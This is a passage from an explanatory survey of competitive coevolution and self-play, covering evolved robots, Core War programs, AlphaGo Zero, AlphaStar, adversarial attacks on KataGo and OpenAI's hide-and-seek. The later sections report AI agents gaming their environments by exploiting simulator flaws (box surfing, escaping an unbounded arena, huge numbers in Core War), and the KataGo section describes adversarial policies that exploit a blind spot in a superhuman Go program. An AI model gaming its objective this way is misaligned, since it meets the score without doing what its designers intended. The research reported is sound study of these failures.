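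Predators either chased the prey or waited for it to come close, and prey either stayed near a wall or kept moving fast. Chasing works against prey that stay still, but fast prey outrun a chaser. Waiting works against fast prey, which eventually come within reach, but not against prey that stay still. The populations therefore kept returning to earlier strategies. In the best run, the prey began to move fast in generation 21, gave this up after 15 generations, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. Averaged over ten runs, later robots did no better than early ones against champions from the whole experiment.

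Nolfi and Floreano argued that cycling is not always a failure, because when no single strategy beats everything the opponents can do, a population can do no better than switch to whatever beats the opponents' current strategy. Their results gave this some support. In three of their four settings, they could quickly evolve a robot from scratch to beat any coevolved champion, however general its skill.

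### Forgetting and disengagement

Forgetting happens when a population loses the ability to beat opponents that its earlier generations could beat. Miconi and Channon observed it when they rebuilt Sims's contest. From a run of 500 generations, they took the champions of every tenth generation on both sides and had them all compete. One population's champion from about generation 110 could beat every opposing champion in the sample, including those from the end of the run. But the population soon replaced it with a creature that did even better against the current opponent. The other side then evolved a counter to the replacement. The older champion would have beaten this counter but was no longer in the population.

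Disengagement occurs when one side wins so completely that selection stops. If every sorting network fails every test, the better networks score no higher than the worse ones and leave no more offspring. The garter snakes that can safely eat every newt in their area are a natural example. According to Cartlidge and Bullock's *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), populations drift at random during disengagement, and good ones are likely to deteriorate. Their remedy is to make parasites less virulent, so that a parasite no longer gets the best score by defeating every host. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) tested this on sorting networks, and its results suggest that reduced virulence can help.

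Learning can also fail to start if the first opponent is too strong. In a more complex arena, where the robots found each other by means of lamps and light sensors, Nolfi and Floreano took the best prey from each of ten coevolution runs and tried to evolve new predators against it. In eight of the ten attempts, even the best predators caught the prey less than 15 per cent of the time. Nearly all the first predators had scored zero, so selection had almost no differences in performance to act on. Predators that had evolved alongside their prey caught the best prey at least 25 per cent of the time in nine of the ten runs. They had started with easy prey, as a beginner in self-play starts with a weak opponent. Only the predators benefited in this way, however, since new prey could learn to escape the coevolved predators without an arms race.

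### Old champions as opponents

The usual remedy for cycling and forgetting is to keep past champions and make newcomers compete against them too. Rosin and Belew proposed this in 1997 and called the archive a Hall of Fame. When Nolfi and Floreano drew opponents at random from all earlier generations, the robots' performance against champions from the whole experiment rose steadily and came close to the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before, but now refined them instead of abandoning them.

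An archive does not always produce better robots, though. In another experiment Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a wide-angle camera. Prey that could see a predator coming had a strategy worth refining, and both sides now improved without an archive. Robots that evolved without an archive tended to beat those that evolved with one, although results varied greatly between runs. Nolfi and Floreano warned that as an archive grows, the current opponent matters less, so the two sides have less reason to respond to each other. Simione and Nolfi add that the archive may contain only a few kinds of opponent, and robots can become too specialised in beating those.

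Miconi and Channon found a similar problem when they matched champions from two separate runs. Some champions in one population had beaten every opponent in their own run, while none in the other had. But the second population was much stronger against opponents from both runs.

In 2019, Simione and Nolfi reduced this problem by evolving ten robots at a time against ten opponents, then ranking them against all 80 robots in the opposing population. The ranking eliminated robots that had improved against the ten but become worse against the others. They describe the result as the first long-term progress by predator and prey robots that extended to opponents the robots had never met.

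### Programs that fight over memory

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) also keeps past champions, and tests the evolved programs against opponents from outside the arms race. It uses Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each of which holds one instruction, and the simulated computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Memory does not separate code from data, so warriors can overwrite their opponents' instructions or their own. A warrior can run many processes at once, and it survives until all of them have stopped. A process stops when it reaches an instruction called DAT. Some warriors scatter DATs through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for the enemy before attacking.

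Survivors share points at every step of a battle. With $N$ warriors and a battle of $T$ steps, warrior $i$ scores

$$F_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T}\,\frac{A_i(\tau)}{\sum_j A_j(\tau)},$$

where $A_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the warrior is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it is not. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5. Warriors therefore benefit both from surviving and from eliminating their rivals early.

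A run starts with a single warrior, $w_0$. The first round evolves a warrior $w_1$ to beat it, the second round evolves $w_2$ to beat both, and so on. In round $t$ the aim is to find

$$w_t = \arg\max_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(w;\, w_0, \ldots, w_{t-1})\big],$$

the warrior with the highest average score in battles with all earlier champions at once. It need not beat each of them separately. Old champions never change after they join the list.

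Within each round, GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from April 2025, supplies the mutations. It receives a manual for the game and an existing warrior to improve, but not the results of that warrior's battles. The algorithm sorts the new programs into a grid by how many threads they start and how much memory they use, and keeps only the best in each cell. A mediocre warrior with unusual behaviour can therefore survive and later lead to a better one. When Kumar and colleagues removed the grid and kept only the best program overall, evolution produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

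### From specialists to generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran one round of evolution, lasting 1,000 steps, against each of 294 warriors written by people. Without evolution, a warrior from the language model beat only 1.7 per cent of the human warriors on average. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1 per cent and beat or tied 96.3 per cent. These combined figures count a result by any evolved warrior, including the one trained against that opponent. A single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9 per cent on average, so most were specialised to the opponent they had trained against.

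They then ran the full arms race 96 times, starting from a different human warrior each time. They measured a champion's generality as the share of 317 human warriors that it beat or tied. Each run trained only against its starting opponent and its own programs, but average generality still rose over the rounds. One particularly strong warrior beat 80 per cent of the human ones outright. The rise in generality is good evidence that ability improved, because the human warriors did not change. It also shows transfer to unfamiliar opponents, though not to other tasks, since these programs can do nothing outside Core War.

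Warriors became more general even when each new one faced only the latest champion. Adding earlier champions had a greater effect on cycles, which Kumar and colleagues counted as sets of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. Training against up to ten previous champions instead of one reduced cycles by 77 per cent. Cycling and progress can evidently happen together, although in Nolfi and Floreano's first experiment the robots cycled without improving on average.

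Much of what the warriors learned would be familiar to human players. One warrior both copied itself and scattered DATs, which are standard tactics. The best warriors usually ran many threads, which makes sense because an opponent has to stop every one. Some programs exploited unforeseen flaws in the simulator, a small example of a specification gap. For instance, some generated astronomically large numbers, and Kumar and colleagues had to modify the simulator.

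### Similar results from different code

Although the 96 runs started from different warriors, their champions came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues described a champion's behaviour by its scores against each of the 317 human warriors. These scores varied less between runs as the rounds went on, and within each run they changed less from one champion to the next. The champions' code, compared using text embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts), differed between runs about as much at the end as at the start. The team likens this convergence in behaviour but not in code to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals.

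The convergence was weak and did not appear in every run. It became clear only when the team combined the results of many runs. It also followed a logarithmic curve, so each doubling of the number of rounds had about the same effect. If each doubling removed a tenth of the initial variation, removing all of it would take 1,024 rounds.

The growing list of opponents accounts for at least part of the slowdown within runs. In round 2 the newest champion is one of two opponents, but in round 20 of an arms race that keeps every champion, it is one of 20. By then the task hardly changes from round to round, so the best warrior for it need not change much either. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this effect, which Nolfi and Floreano warned about in 1998. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that the warriors could no longer improve.

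This explanation works less well for why separate runs became more alike, because each run had its own list of opponents. If the task stopped changing, each run would tend to stay where it was. Kumar and colleagues had not expected this convergence, and suggest that the runs were approaching a single general-purpose way of fighting. That would fit the rise in generality, and would mean that the warriors were adapting to Core War as a whole as well as to particular opponents.

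Greater success could also make warriors look more alike, since two warriors that each beat 90 per cent of their opponents must both beat at least 80 per cent of them. But this probably does not explain the whole effect. If each result is either a success or a failure, and two warriors' results are independent, then warriors that each succeed against 28 per cent of opponents will get the same result against about 60 per cent. As their success rate rises from there, chance agreement exceeds 60 per cent only once the rate passes about 72 per cent. The warrior that beat 80 per cent was chosen as a strong example, so the average was probably well below 80 per cent.

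The language model is another possible cause. The same model wrote the mutations in every run, so it may have tended to produce the same tactics each time. The code stayed varied, which suggests that the model didn't simply keep writing nearly the same program, but programs with different code can still use the same tactic.

The scores against human-written warriors are also not enough to conclude that the arms race was running out of novelty. A new tactic that works only against other evolved warriors might not affect these scores, and two warriors can earn similar scores by fighting in different ways. The variety in the code does not show that invention continued either, because much of it may not affect how the warriors fight.

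Kumar and colleagues suggest evolving many warriors at the same time, so that old opponents also adapt. This would keep the task changing, but might bring back the cycles that fixed champions help to prevent. *DEI* ("Diversity in Evolutionary Inference") instead extends their method by using several language models to evolve warriors in parallel and share their best programs after each round. It reports that this produces more robust warriors than self-play with a single model. To find out whether the model caused the convergence, researchers would need to run each model separately and see whether their champions still became alike.

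## Self-play in Go and StarCraft

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, whereas the Core War programs trained against a fixed list of old champions. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which had trained first on human games, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which had used no human games, beat that version of AlphaGo 100 games to none.

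### How the program learned from its own games

AlphaGo Zero contains a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random weights, so its first guesses are uninformative.

Before each move, the program plays out promising moves several turns ahead, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and devotes more of the search to moves that turn out well. Suppose the network gives move X a probability of 60 per cent and move Y only 10 per cent. A search of 800 steps finds that X soon loses a group of stones, so it spends 100 steps on X, 600 on Y and the rest on other moves. The program will then probably play Y, although the network alone favoured X.

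The program plays both sides like this until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's choices (75 per cent for Y) and its estimates towards the actual result. Let $p_a$ be the network's probability for move $a$, $\pi_a$ the share of the search spent on that move, $v$ the predicted result and $z$ the actual one (1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Apart from a small penalty on large network parameters, training reduces

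$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a.$$

The network learns by imitating a stronger player, which is the same network with search added. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better moves to imitate. David Wu, who created the open-source Go program KataGo, describes this as a feedback loop in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The opponent improves at the same rate, and *Automatic Curricula in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graepel, 2020) gives AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, as an example of an autocurriculum.

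AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it was the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. It slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go, without using the fact that a rotated board is equivalent to the original. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that in chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero still won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. However, it had to learn each game from scratch, because its skill at one game did not transfer to another.

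### Why the programs passed human level

Board games suit this method well. A program can score every game exactly and automatically, so it can play millions of them. The score also measures what the designers want, which leaves little room for a specification gap. A search can compute the exact position that follows each move, and playing an opponent of equal strength keeps the results informative. The method doesn't depend on human knowledge of the game, so human skill doesn't limit how strong the program can become.

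Later programs have built on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) learned to plan without knowing the rules in advance, and researchers have since applied self-play to language models. KataGo reached a higher level than earlier open programs with much less computation. It beat one of them, ELF OpenGo, after the equivalent of 513 days of training on a single graphics processor. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

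StarCraft games also have a clear winner, but self-play alone works much less well there than in Go. This is largely because a StarCraft player that beats its current opponent can still lose to earlier ones.

### Separating skill from rock-paper-scissors

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a game by a function $\phi(v,w)$, the amount by which agent $v$ beats agent $w$. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, $\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$. The game is transitive if each agent has a rating $f$ that fully explains its results:

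$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

A game is cyclic if every agent's wins and losses average to zero over all opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

Take three players. A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3, and A and C draw. Each player's rating is its average payoff, counting a zero against itself:

$$f(A) = \frac{0+3+0}{3} = 1, \qquad f(B) = \frac{-3+0+3}{3} = 0, \qquad f(C) = \frac{0-3+0}{3} = -1.$$

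Subtracting what the ratings predict from the actual results leaves the cyclic part.

| Pair | Actual result | Predicted by ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C against A | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2. A is the best player on average, but C's way of playing makes up for the whole difference in their ratings.

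*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that this split is unique for a given population, but the ratings change if the population does. If a second player identical to C joins, A and B both average 0.75, although A still beats B by 3. A missing player can be more misleading. In a population with only rock and paper, paper looks like the better player, and the results contain no evidence of scissors.

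Self-play suits transitive games, because an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones.

In a purely cyclic game, the same procedure goes nowhere. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of a disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc and

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1w_2 - v_2w_1.$$

In a game where players choose points in a disc of radius 1, the best reply to any point on the edge is the point a quarter-turn clockwise. An agent that starts at (1, 0) and keeps switching to the best reply to its current position moves to (0, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 1), and back to (1, 0). Each new position beats the previous one, but after four wins the agent is no better than when it started.

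Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed training a whole population of agents and adding new ones that can win in ways the existing agents can't. This produced much stronger populations than self-play in highly cyclic games where players divide limited resources among several contests.

### The spinning top

Real games contain both parts, and Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the mixture changes with skill. They compared a game to a spinning top whose height represents strength and whose width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide at middling strength, where players have many styles that counter each other. It is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and narrow where play is close to perfect.

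Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the cycles can be very long. In many games, players can make a number of moves while either can still win or lose. They could use these moves as a code to identify themselves, then play out the result that a prearranged list gives for that pair. The list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. Noughts and crosses allows at least 47 such strategies, and Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$.

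These strategies often lose on purpose, so nobody would play them in earnest. The proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that they become rare among strong players. For evidence of the latter, Czarnecki and colleagues tested sampled strategies in nine games and found the expected shape.

The spinning-top picture also explains why populations help. Suppose the strategies at one level are rock, paper and scissors, and every strategy at the next level beats all three. A new strategy that has to beat only rock may be paper, but one that has to beat all three must come from the higher level. The population needs to be large enough to cover the cycles at its level. This is infeasible where the top is widest but becomes easier towards the point.

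### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other. They act at the same time, and each sees only the areas around their own units. Balduzzi and colleagues note that such conditions often produce cycles of strategies. A player who attacks very early can beat one who invests in the economy. Early defences stop the attack, but a player who invests instead can outproduce the defender. An agent that trains only against its current self can keep cycling through these strategies. Learning from scratch is also difficult, because a beginner must make thousands of sensible decisions before winning a game.

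DeepMind's AlphaStar (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019) began by imitating human games, which probably let it start above the widest part of the spinning top. Its agents then trained in a league of three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. The league regularly saved frozen copies of these agents as future opponents.

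The league had one main agent for each of the game's three races, which have different units and buildings. The main agents were meant to become strong against every opponent. They played about a third of their games against current main agents and half against the league's past players, more often those they were less likely to beat. If a main agent beats a past player with probability $x$, that player is chosen with a weight such as $(1-x)^2$, so an opponent the agent beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one it beats 90 per cent of the time. The remaining games were mostly against past players that the main agents had forgotten how to beat.

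The main exploiters played against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, while the league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. An exploiter could be a poor player overall because it only had to use one trick often enough for the main agents to learn to counter it. After saving a copy of itself, a main exploiter restarted from the network that imitated human players, and a league exploiter sometimes did the same. Besides preserving old problems, as an archive of past champions does, exploiters search for new ones.

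After 44 days of training, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest rank on the game's public server, with all three races. It ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. In comparison runs, adding exploiters made the main agents stronger and harder to exploit. This is good evidence that the league worked, but AlphaStar's skill did not come from competition alone. Human games supplied its starting point and continued to guide its exploration. Unlike the Go programs, AlphaStar did not far surpass the best human players.

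### Bad play that beats superhuman programs

KataGo trained without exploiters. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but learned only from its own moves. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

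The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into ending the game by passing while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

Another attacker, trained against the modified program, found a more serious weakness. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often predicts victory with over 99 per cent confidence until the move before the capture. It lost 97 per cent of its games when using 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. It still lost 36 of 50 games with ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14 per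 cent as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so the three form an intransitive cycle. In the strict version of the spinning top, every strategy at a higher level beats every strategy below it. A cycle can then exist only within one level, so KataGo would have to share a level with amateurs. This doesn't refute the shape that Czarnecki and colleagues found among their sampled strategies, but a sample without specialised attackers has the same problem as the population without scissors.

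People can learn the trick too. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally make his defeat almost certain. Others have used the trick against several independently trained Go programs. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

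### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but attackers that were trained further could still beat KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two new ones. In the first new defence, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network can.

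Each defence failed against a new attacker. These are the win rates against programs using 65,536 search steps per move. The first comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, and the others come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Program under attack | Defence | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Training on ring positions | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with more positions | 56 |
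| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated training against attackers | 42 |
| Vision transformer | Different kind of network | 78 |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. Another attacker found an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. This attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 search steps, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

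The nine-round experiment was an arms race in the strict sense because it passed the rematch test for escalation, with each side generally beating all of the other's earlier versions. Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate attacker without using the intermediate versions of KataGo. The attacker used less than 5 per cent of the computing used for the final defender, yet won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 steps, so the nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat. But KataGo's success against earlier attackers poorly predicted its performance against a new one, as Miconi and Channon had warned about evolved creatures.

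Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved. Ring-shaped groups vary in too many ways for the training examples to cover them all. The KataGo project has also released transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that they have made its Go analysis significantly stronger. Tseng's results give little reason to expect that transformers alone will remove the weakness.

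KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo played three games against it. Seoul Shinmun's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) reports that he won the second with a two-stone head start. According to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), he then won the series two games to one by avoiding fights and building territory. One of the world's best players could therefore beat KataGo in ordinary play with a two-stone head start, while the researcher who knew the trick had beaten an earlier version after giving it nine stones.

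### Mistakes that a copy does not punish

Self-play can fail to correct such a weakness because both players share it. Suppose two copies of a program both evaluate a ring-shaped group as safe when it is not. Neither tries to capture it, so neither loses because of the mistake, and training does not correct it. Ring-shaped groups are also rare in self-play, so the program has few chances to learn about them. It still plays well against human professionals, who were not part of its training, because they mostly play in ways that self-play has explored.

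In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training covers only a tiny fraction of possible positions, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing a single opponent with the same habits may discourage exploration. A lack of varied opponents cannot fully explain the failures, because in the nine-round experiment 18 per cent of KataGo's training games in each round were against an attacker, and it still failed against slightly different rings. Amateurs can learn to handle these rings from a few examples, so part of the problem may be how neural networks generalise.

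A larger and more varied league might help with either problem. It would take a lot of computing, since finding the attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues recommend faster ways of finding varied attacks, and training methods that maintain a population of strategies, as AlphaStar's did.

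## Hide-and-seek and emergent tool use

AlphaStar's agents started by imitating human players. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether competition could teach agents to use tools without demonstrations or rewards for tool use. The experiment is still the best-known example of an artificial autocurriculum.

### The arena and the score

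One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with realistic physics. Each game has a new random layout of fixed walls and rooms, with loose boxes and ramps. An agent can move, turn, drag an object that is in front of it, or lock the object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The simulator gives agents the positions of whatever is in front of them and in their line of sight, so they don't have to interpret images.

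A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside the arena gets −10. Agents get no reward for touching a box or building anything.

They can still learn to do these things, because objects affect who can see whom. Suppose the hiders usually stay out of sight for 36 of the 144 steps, for a score of 36 − 108 = −72. In one game, a hider happens to drag a box into a doorway. The seekers take much longer to get in, so the hiders stay out of sight for 108 steps and score 108 − 36 = +72. Training makes the actions that preceded an unusually good score a little more likely, so the hiders will block doorways more often. Once they do it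 reliably, the seekers have a new problem to solve.

### Six phases

Baker and colleagues identified six phases. The timings below are theirs, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Phase | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Seekers chase the hiders, who run away | Early in training |
| Forts | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
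| Ramps | Seekers push a ramp against a fort, climb it and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the forts | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before the seekers can use them | About 458 million |

In box surfing, a seeker drags a box to a ramp that the hiders have locked, then climbs the ramp to get onto the box, which is too tall to climb from the ground. The simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground. If the seeker grips the box while doing this, the box moves too, and the seeker can ride it to the fort and look over the wall.

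Baker and colleagues expected the race to end at ramp defence, because the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only useful tool. No new strategy appeared for the next 270 million games, more than half the total needed to reach the sixth phase. If the team had stopped training at 300 million games, they would have reported four phases and an apparently finished race. A long plateau is therefore weak evidence that an arms race is over, as phage lambda's switch to a new receptor also showed.

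Baker and colleagues nevertheless called the range of possible strategies in this race "inherently bounded" and did not expect more than six to emerge without changes to the arena. This is plausible because hiders that have locked every ramp and box leave the seekers nothing to move. The race would then have ended because the arena offered no further useful moves, whereas coevolution in the phage experiments slowed as resistance and infectivity carried larger fitness penalties.

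The paper also gives a second figure for ramp defence. In a test of how the scale of training affects progress, the standard agents reached it after 132.3 million games (31.7 billion steps and 34 hours of training), a fifth more than the 110 million in the account of the phases. The paper doesn't define when agents have reached a phase, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. The lower figure may mark the first clear signs of the behaviour, and the higher one when it was well established. A post by OpenAI weakly supports this reading, because it describes the scaling test as measuring time "to convergence". The timings of the phases are also approximate, and Quanta Magazine puts box surfing at almost 390 million games.

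The sequence looks more like escalation than a cycle, because the hiders added each defence to the earlier ones. Hiders that have locked the ramps and boxes and sealed themselves in should also be safe from seekers that only know how to chase. Rematches between agents from different phases would test this directly. Baker and colleagues identified the phases mainly from behaviour, such as how far agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that these statistics can be ambiguous, and that the reward doesn't show whether both teams are improving or neither is.

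### What the result depended on

The later phases required training with large batches. A batch is the play collected before each update to the agents' neural network, and Baker and colleagues measured it in stretches of ten steps. The agents reached ramp defence with batches of 32,000 stretches or more, but not with 8,000 or 16,000 in the number of games allowed. Increasing the batch beyond 32,000 saved a good deal of time but hardly changed how many games the agents needed.

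Large batches may help because agents rarely discover useful behavior by chance. Once the hiders can build a good fort, the seekers get the same poor score almost whatever they do, unless one happens to push a ramp to the right place and climb it. This resembles the disengagement that stopped some early coevolution experiments, and it may be why the seekers took 75 million games to respond to forts. The hiders took only 10 million to respond to ramps, perhaps because they already knew how to drag and lock things.

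Research on a simpler arena, which has a single room in one corner and where only the first four phases occur, supports this explanation. *AutoDIME* (2022) reports that skills are harder to discover in a larger arena because agents are less likely to move an object in a useful way by chance. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), researchers made a seeker more likely to use a ramp by chance, and so learn to use it, by favouring starting positions with the ramp already against the wall and the seeker beside it.

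Baker and colleagues also found that fewer of the strategies emerged when they randomised less of the arena. Hiders can learn one good routine if the layout never changes, but changing layouts favour skills that work with whatever walls and boxes are available.

The strategies also depended on the properties of the objects. Forts protected hiders because seekers could not unlock the hiders' boxes, and seekers needed ramps because the boxes were too tall to climb. Some of the boxes were long, so hiders could use them as walls and build forts in the open. The designers did not script these strategies, but they chose objects that made them possible and useful. They presumably had some idea of what agents might do with ramps and lockable boxes, and according to Quanta Magazine, the first four phases did not surprise the team.

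### Exploiting the simulator

The agents also used the arena in ways its designers had not intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes an early version that had no outer boundary. Hiders learned to pick up a wall during their head start and run backwards for ever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. This satisfied the scoring rule, and the hiders always won. The researchers responded by enclosing the arena and adding the penalty for leaving it.

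Other exploits relied on errors in the simulated physics. Hiders could force a ramp through the wall and out of the game by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, so seekers could no longer use it. Packt Hub repeats another of OpenAI's examples, in which seekers used a ramp against a wall to launch themselves into the air.

Box surfing is also an exploit, because it works only if an agent can push itself along without touching the ground. Baker and colleagues count it as the fifth of their six strategies, but they also list it among the inaccuracies that agents exploited, and they call for ways to build environments without such unwanted behaviour. The sixth strategy is a defence against box surfing. If the simulator had let agents move only while on the ground, the race might well have ended at ramp defence, as the team expected. The best evidence that the competition went beyond what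 its designers foresaw therefore depends on a flaw in the simulator, though the agents still had to discover a long sequence of actions to exploit it.

### Competition compared with curiosity

Agents can also learn without a specified task if they receive rewards for novelty. Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with count-based exploration, which tracks how often an agent has visited each state and gives larger rewards for less-visited ones. The reward is typically proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits, so the hundredth visit to a state earns a tenth as much as the first.

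When agents were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, their behavior depended on what counted as a state. If it included only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved the boxes around. If it included everything that the hide-and-seek agents could observe, they interacted with the boxes less, since there were many easier ways to reach an unfamiliar state, such as turning to face a new direction. OpenAI describes the movement of objects in both cases as seemingly undirected, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

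OpenAI concluded that competition would probably scale better than rewarding novelty as environments became more complex. The experiment gives this view some support, because a rival makes some states matter more than others, which novelty alone does not do. But the researchers judged the agents mainly by whether people could recognise a purpose in their behaviour. Hide-and-seek is a human game that rewards concealment, so it is unsurprising that its results look more purposeful to people. The comparison also covers only a few ways of rewarding novelty.

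### Five tests of transfer

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful beyond the game, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks. They compared networks trained on hide-and-seek with networks trained by count-based exploration and with untrained networks. For the counting task, they kept each network fixed and trained only a small added component to output the answer. For the other four tasks, all the networks continued to learn.

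| Task | What the agent had to do | Result of training on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch objects leave its view and say how many went to the right | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
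| Blueprint construction | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as an untrained network, but slower learning |

The hiders had learned to build shelters around themselves, but this gave them no advantage in building one around a cylinder. According to OpenAI's post, the agents evidently could place objects precisely but could not use that skill in another context after a little further training. The post also says that hide-and-seek helped on three of the tasks but did not drastically improve performance or learning speed.

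Baker and colleagues suggested that the agents' skills were "entangled", so that a network could not easily separate how to place a box from when hiders should place it. They thought the gains on three tasks came from reusing ways of representing the arena, such as tracking where things are, rather than whole skills. The tests don't establish this explanation, but it fits the failure on shelter construction.

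They also tested agents from each of the six phases. Scores on navigation tasks improved as hide-and-seek training went on, which the team took as a sign of better memory. Scores on construction tasks were unrelated to progress through the phases, and gains in counting were temporary. Agents that had gone through more rounds of the arms race had thus mastered more strategies in the game but were not generally more capable.

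In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint challenged such work by asking whether it aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to produce agents that can solve unfamiliar problems on the spot, as humans and other higher animals can. The transfer results suggest that the training mostly fitted the agents to one niche. Baker told the magazine that the agents were very far from anything he would consider intelligent, and he did not present the game as a reliable model of evolution.

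### Attempts to repeat the experiment

In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) ran the closest replication, using the same arena, network and training settings on their own computing system. Their agents went through the first four phases up to five times as fast in real time as OpenAI had reported. They attribute the speedup to their system's efficiency. It used a batch of 320,000 steps, and none of the other publicly available systems they tried could handle the experiment at that scale. Team member Yi Wu had also worked on the original experiment, so the replication was not fully independent.

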